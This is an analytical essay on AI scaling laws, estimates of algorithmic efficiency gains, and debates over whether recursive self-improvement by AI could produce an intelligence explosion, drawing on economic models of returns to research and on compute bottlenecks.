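Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.9, the value Gundlach and colleagues use for their data, and a model has a loss of 2.9. The model is then as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely ones. With 90 times the compute, the loss falls to 2.4, which corresponds to 11 tokens. With 8,100 times the compute, it falls to 2.15, or between 8 and 9 tokens, and no amount of compute brings the number below about 6.7. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown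 about fivefold a year. At that pace, a 90-fold increase takes a little under three years.

The factor of 90 does not hold in every study. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 in their own, much smaller experiments, and a comparable study found values between 0.092 and 0.106. At 0.093, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute. The studies used different text and divided it into tokens differently, which changes both what the model has to predict and how well it predicts it.

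Returns diminish steeply under any of these exponents, but less steeply than in exponential search. With the Chinchilla exponent, dividing the reducible loss by m takes about m^6.5 times the compute, which is a large but polynomial increase. The scaling law describes one design trained in one way, and a better design can change any of its three constants.

### Estimates of yearly gains

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known early estimate, based on a statistical model fitted to data on hundreds of language models. It estimates that the compute needed for a given quality of text prediction fell to about a third of its previous level each year, or by a factor of some 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Parker Whitfill later argued that this estimate could be far too high, because developers with more compute also tended to have better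 methods, and the two advantages are hard to separate with this kind of statistical model.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different route. Most tests of AI become too easy within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. The researchers therefore placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, on which a model scores about 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals the model's capability. They then assumed that

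capability = k · ln(training compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had trained models of several sizes in the same way, so the differences in capability came from compute. The average k was 0.168.

Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, a developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the training compute, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. But a small error in k changes this factor a lot, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of about 4, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a factor of about 20. Ho and colleagues put the full range of the yearly factor at 1 to 50.

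Their figures also give a rough breakdown of progress at the frontier, where capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods and data contributed about 0.3 units of that, which leaves about 0.25 for extra compute. But the contribution from methods and data could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so their share could be anywhere from less than a fifth to about nine tenths.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates of algorithmic progress and finds that their error bars range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The simplest method is to choose a score and find the model that reaches it with the least training compute each year. Because the trend is fitted to only a handful of models, this method has occasionally produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold gain in a year. Comparing just two models suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year,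 since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did far better on a broad exam called MMLU.

Estimates also differ because researchers count different things. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT retained 97 per cent of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, for 3 per cent of its training compute, but only because BERT had already been trained. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models for this reason. The Epoch AI review's guess is that efficiency grows about tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

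### Gains that grow with compute

To measure the contribution of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers, with at most 29 million parameters, and removed improvements that developers had introduced over the years. Most of these changes had individually saved less than half of the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency, but together the changes made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading earlier design, which reads text one token at a time.

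When Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for the improvements they didn't test, the total rose to about 76, still hundreds of times smaller than 22,000. They attribute most of the gap to the size of the training run. In their experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

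Scaling laws explain why the advantage can keep growing. Suppose both designs have the same irreducible loss, but the reducible loss falls as C^(−α) for the old design and as C^(−α′) for the new one, with α′ larger than α. Setting the two losses equal shows that the new design's compute advantage is

f(C) = constant × C^(1 − α/α′).

If α′ is 0.093 and α is, for example, 0.06, the exponent is about 0.35, so every tenfold increase in compute more than doubles the advantage. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the measured efficiency of the new design would rise by about 65 per cent a year even without any further inventions.

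A change in how developers divide compute between larger networks and more training text also mattered more at larger scales. An influential 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger networks. The Chinchilla study showed that the amount of text should grow as fast as the size of the network.

At 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7-fold to the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6-fold to everything else they included. These multiply to about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations would have gained perhaps 20-fold over the same period, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would bring in ten years.

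The rate of progress therefore depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of this series grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer.

The exact numbers are unreliable because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions concern runs of more than 10²². A small error in the measured slope would therefore change the total greatly. Better settings might also have helped the LSTMs, which nobody has tuned at large scale as thoroughly as transformers. But the qualitative finding matches results from older software. New SAT solvers gained more on the new machine than on the old one, and better algorithms for finding similar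 items saved more on large collections than on small ones. In all three cases, the value of a better method depended on the available computation or the size of the problem.

### Better data

Many of these estimates count better training data as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge has argued, in a post discussed on *LessWrong* as *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, that better data accounts for most of what people attribute to better methods. Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text from each period between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text.

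With 10¹⁹ operations per run, switching from the oldest text to the newest improved the model as much as using 12 times as much compute. Switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. The oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest came from a far larger part of the web, and its makers had trained a classifier to pick out the text that improves a model most.

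Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains overlap considerably. The newest recipe and newest text together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold.

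The result may not hold for large models. A small network can retain only a little of its training data, so careful selection helps it more than it would help a network with hundreds of times the capacity. The test also consisted of fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and other data might have produced better results on a programming test. Patel and Han add that many design changes were useful mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down. Small runs rarely break down, so the experiment does not measure that benefit.

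The table brings the estimates together. Each number is the factor by which efficiency grows in a year.

| Source | Yearly gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Small training runs with public recipes and text, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Experiments on design and training, extrapolated to large runs, 2012–2023 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3 | Statistics on text prediction, 2012–2023 |
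| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1 to 50) | Statistics on test scores of leading models |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | The author's judgement, with all stages of training included |

The lower figures come from controlled experiments that leave out much of what developers do. The higher ones come from real models, and outsiders often have to guess how much compute those models used. The higher figures also depend on test scores, which developers can raise by preparing a model for the kind of questions a test contains. These gains count as efficiency even if they carry over poorly to other work.

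The claim that progress comes mainly from extra computation fits the record better for prediction than for search. In about a decade up to 2023, the training compute of language models grew by around seven orders of magnitude, while algorithmic efficiency grew by about three and a half on the estimate of Gundlach and colleagues and a little over four on the older estimate. On these figures, extra compute accounted for between three fifths and two thirds of the improvement in text prediction, measured in orders of magnitude. But developers would have made far less progress with the same computers if they had kept using LSTMs, or with the transformer if they had lacked those computers.

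In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. Yet Ho and colleagues place GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, about as much as the frontier usually gains in a year. Extra training compute can't explain that gain, but extra computation contributed to it, because GPT-5 at this setting is a reasoning model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models use much more computation for every answer.

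## The argument that complexity prevents rapid self-improvement

Human researchers found most of the better methods behind these gains. If AI systems took over that work, each improved system might find the next improvement sooner than the last one did. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good called such a process an "intelligence explosion". Naam argued against it in two guest posts on a novelist's blog, saying that the difficulty of creating a mind probably grows much faster than the mind's intelligence. Hertling (2014) replied in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, comparing the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, since the answer depends on several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

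### Naam's arithmetic

Naam takes his example from chemistry, where even the fastest approximate simulations take time that grows as the square of the problem's size. Suppose that designing a mind of level I likewise takes I² units of work. A machine twice as able as the team that built it does twice as much work, so the mind it designs reaches √2, or about 1.41, times the team's level, which is only about 70 per cent of the machine's own. Gwern, who quotes this version in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that the machine could copy itself and get 100 per cent with almost no work.

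Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the post, has different figures. The machine designs a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, the next gain is 19 per cent, and the gains keep shrinking until intelligence has doubled in total. These figures follow if a team at level 1 can build a machine at level 2, a designer at level I does I times as much work in the same time, and the work required grows with the square of the level being built. A designer at level I can then build a machine at level 2√I, so progress stops at level 4, because 2√4 is 4.

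This ceiling depends on Naam's unstated assumption that every design starts from nothing. Engineers normally build on what earlier engineers learned. If each generation adds its work to the total so far, and the work required still grows with the square of the intelligence being designed, the result is the second column of the table. Both columns give intelligence as a multiple of the original human team's.

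| Generation | Every design starts over | Designs build on earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 17.8 |

The second column grows without limit, but only by about two units per generation. Naam's conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form. If the computation required grows as the square and the amount of computing hardware stays fixed, self-improvement continues at a steady pace rather than accelerating.

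The work required may not grow as the square. Naam offers this as an analogy, and nobody has defined "design a more intelligent mind" precisely enough to give it a complexity class. A more concrete version of the argument is based on NP-hard problems involved in building computers, such as arranging components on a chip to keep the wires short, or packing data of different sizes into memory. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, cites proofs that some hard problems stay just as hard even when the best solution to a closely related instance is already known.

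A chip designer needs only a layout that is better than the last one, even if it isn't the best possible. Yampolskiy goes further and infers that, for problems with no fast exact method, better solutions will come only from more hardware, not from higher intelligence. The history of solvers contradicts this. On the same computer, integer-programming software from 2020 was about 50 times faster than software from 2001.

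### From hard problems to small consequences

As Gwern reconstructs it, the wider argument claims that the best agent can solve only slightly larger hard problems than its rivals, that doing so earns only slightly greater rewards, and that slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run. It concludes that AIs have only a small effect, both individually and together.

Gwern disputes every step of this argument. Most tasks don't require exact solutions to every instance, and an agent can also change the task. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person can follow lines painted on the floor.

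Gwern disputes the claim that the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than other agents, pointing to faster code, special-purpose chips and greater spending. These help little when a method's running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The claim holds for such methods until someone finds a better algorithm or accepts an approximate answer.

The last steps of the argument are the weakest, because small advantages can decide a contest and can add up. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent per game against Carlsen. Treating that as its chance of winning each game, Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Similarly, a difference of a few percentage points in costs can exceed a shipping company's whole profit margin.

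AIs would also be numerous. A human Go champion takes many years to train, and every child has to start from scratch, whereas anyone with the hardware can copy a trained program. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

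These replies defeat the claim that AI must have small effects, but they provide little evidence about how quickly AI could improve itself. An AI could transform the economy even if each further improvement took years of work, so the case for rapid self-improvement needs separate evidence.

### Hardness in place of intelligence

Keith Adams, an investor who helped to start Facebook's AI research laboratory, thinks the whole debate uses the wrong concept. In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he observes that no theorem in mathematics or computer science bounds "intelligence", whereas complexity theory classifies problems regardless of the method used to solve them. He argues that NP-hard problems occur naturally, so they will limit a superintelligence just as they limit people. He also suggests using hard problems to build barriers around AI systems, as cryptographers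 use them to build ciphers.

He is right that hardness is better defined, but it is a property of problems and can't be used to rank two imperfect solvers. One Go program can beat another every time, even though both face the same hard game. A cipher's designer also picks hard instances deliberately, whereas nobody picks the instances that occur in chip design or software engineering, so those aren't guaranteed to be hard.

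Adams's standard also counts against Naam's argument, because if intelligence has no technical definition, no one can prove that increasing it takes quadratic or exponential time. The opposite view, in the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI*, is that complexity theory has no practical bearing on AI. That is close to the truth about self-improvement, since no hardness theorem exists for it.

### What a closed program can add to itself

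Another argument is based on information rather than computational steps. Matt Mahoney, whose proof Yampolskiy reports, considers a program that writes an improved successor, which writes another, and so on without outside input. The Kolmogorov complexity of the nth program exceeds that of the first by at most O(log n).

The proof is that anyone who has the first program and the number n can recover the nth program by running the first and counting rewrites. The shortest description of the nth program is therefore no longer than the combined descriptions of the first program, the number n and a fixed piece of code for the counting. A billion takes about 40 bits in Legg's encoding, so a billion rewrites lengthen the program's shortest description by at most about 40 bits, plus that fixed code. The same bound holds with t computing steps in place of n rewrites, since the number of steps also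 determines the program's current state.

Under Legg's Theorem 4.3, a program that can predict every sequence up to complexity n must have a complexity of about n itself. Combined with the previous result, this means that a billion rewrites can raise a closed program's n by only about 40, plus a constant. Yampolskiy concludes that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice.

AlphaZero shows that a program can go from random moves to superhuman play with almost no increase in its Kolmogorov complexity. It starts with the rules of a game and a network of random numbers, and it learns only from games against itself. In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. If its random choices come from a short seed, the trained network has hardly more Kolmogorov complexity than the untrained program,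 because rerunning the training would reproduce it. The improvement came from a long calculation, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how much calculation a result requires.

Yampolskiy's attempted impossibility proof has the same gap. He supposes that a program cannot solve some problem but rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting could count as part of the original program's solution, so the original could solve the problem, contradicting the assumption. This shows only that self-modification doesn't extend what a program could eventually do on its own. A program that solves a problem in a second is far more useful than one that needs a century, even if the slow one would eventually write the fast one.

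The bound also applies only to closed systems. A program that reads a gigabyte of new measurements can gain up to eight billion bits, and AI developers constantly give their systems new data and experimental results.

Self-improvement can stall even when no theorem requires it to. Yampolskiy's example is a program that speeds up other programs and then works on its own code. It might become 20 per cent faster the first time and 3 per cent faster the second, and soon find nothing more to change. Each version runs faster but uses the same optimization techniques as the one before. For self-improvement to continue, a new version must find improvements that the old one could not have found in the time available.

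### Returns to research effort

Economists have a model that can replace Naam's curve, and it has a parameter that researchers can estimate. Let A be the efficiency of AI methods, so that A doubles when a given result takes half as much compute. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. With L researchers, efficiency grows at the rate

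dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since twice as many people rarely find twice as much. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the computers can run, so L is proportional to A and

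dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β).

The percentage growth rate of A rises over time if λ is greater than β. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, r, so the threshold is r = 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers. If r is ½, doubling efficiency again in the same time takes four times the research effort, so progress slows. If r is 2, it takes only about 1.4 times the effort, so progress speeds up.

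Naam's quadratic scaling corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 2 in this model. Then r is ½ and A grows by a constant amount per year, much as in the second column of the table above.

Measured values of r have mostly been higher. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. In Naam's terms, the effort needed to reach a level would grow as its 0.5th to 0.8th power instead of its square. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They stress that the uncertainty is substantial. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly describes an earlier study by Ege Erdil and colleagues as suggestive but not conclusive.

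The model also differs from Naam's argument, which was about a growing level of ability. A measures how efficiently AI systems run, so the equation describes a growing number of equally able researchers, as Forethought points out.

Naam's best historical evidence is Intel, which uses its own chips to design better ones, yet the doubling time of Moore's law stayed roughly constant. The pace stayed steady because faster chips did only a small part of the designers' work, not because returns in chip research were low. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s, a rise of some 7 per cent a year. The number of transistors on a chip meanwhile grew by the equivalent of about 35 per cent a year on the same logarithmic scale. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of roughly 5. *From Grind to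 Grasp* (2026) makes the related point that progress can still accelerate when each improvement takes more work than the last, provided that the amount of work done grows faster.

For rapid self-improvement, r must be high and better AI must also produce more research. How much more it produces depends on what research requires besides AI.

### Compute as a bottleneck

AI researchers test their ideas by training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same computers may come up with more ideas than they can test.

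Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace missing experiments. If σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, adding researchers can raise the effective research effort only up to a limit. For example, if σ is ½ and the two inputs matter equally at first, even infinitely many researchers only double the effort. If σ is exactly 1, there is no limit, and a hundred times as many researchers raise the effort tenfold. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1, an explosion driven by software alone would require research to be so fruitful that a constant number of human researchers could already have caused one.

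They tried to estimate σ from how companies changed their mix of staff and compute as prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the results inconclusive. The answer depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that an explosion from software alone isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion. It may be possible if researchers can learn what they need from small models. Small experiments can be misleading, as the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales suggests, but better extrapolation methods might reduce this problem.

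Training compute could also become a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals T · min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until someone builds more computers.

Training time also limits how fast AI can improve itself. A large training run can take three months or more. If each generation of AI takes at least that long, there are at most four generations a year, and capability stays finite after any finite time, however large the jumps between generations. Forethought proves that capability can grow towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time per generation shrinks rapidly towards zero. This result rules out very little that matters in practice. Growth can be faster than any exponential without approaching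 infinity at a particular date, and most people would call four enormous jumps in a year an explosion. Developers can also improve a finished model by further training, which takes less time than training a new one from scratch.

### How close the loop is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use a condition that applies before AI has taken over all the research. AI progress accelerates without any further growth in staff or compute if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the returns to research r, the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 per cent, and the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

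They set the first number, r, at 1 because the efficiency of AI methods and the inputs to AI research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks. In past data, one point on the index corresponds to about 15 per cent more compute or an equal gain in efficiency. With r at 1, research effort must also rise by about 15 per cent per point for progress to keep its pace. If better models supply that increase by themselves, progress sustains itself, and if they supply more, it accelerates.

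The evidence on what they supply is poor. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, a little over half of what the condition requires. Meeting the condition would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

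Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point. But the 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier models.

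The result also depends heavily on r. With the fourfold figure, the product is about 0.56 if r is 1, but slightly above 1 if r is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. So the calculation is weak evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration had begun, and weaker evidence about the next few years.

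Direct measures of automation have risen much faster than this calculation might suggest. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Neither figure measures how fast models improve, and engineers can produce eight times as much code without models improving eight times as fast, particularly if the engineers were already waiting for experiments to finish.

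### Easy gains and their ceilings

Some of the clearest measurements of AI improving AI come from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-writing system. In May 2025 the company reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up one operation used in training its Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. A scheduling rule it found recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

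A 23 per cent gain shrank to 1 per cent because, on these figures, the operation took up only about 5 per cent of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that 5 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect many gains from AI to follow this pattern, with progress speeding up while AI improves the parts it is good at, then stalling when the other parts take up most of the time. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

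Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help with a harvest but reach only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500, and that most of that time went to ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for about four such steps, to improve on a record from March 2026. The agents made only small contributions (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*).
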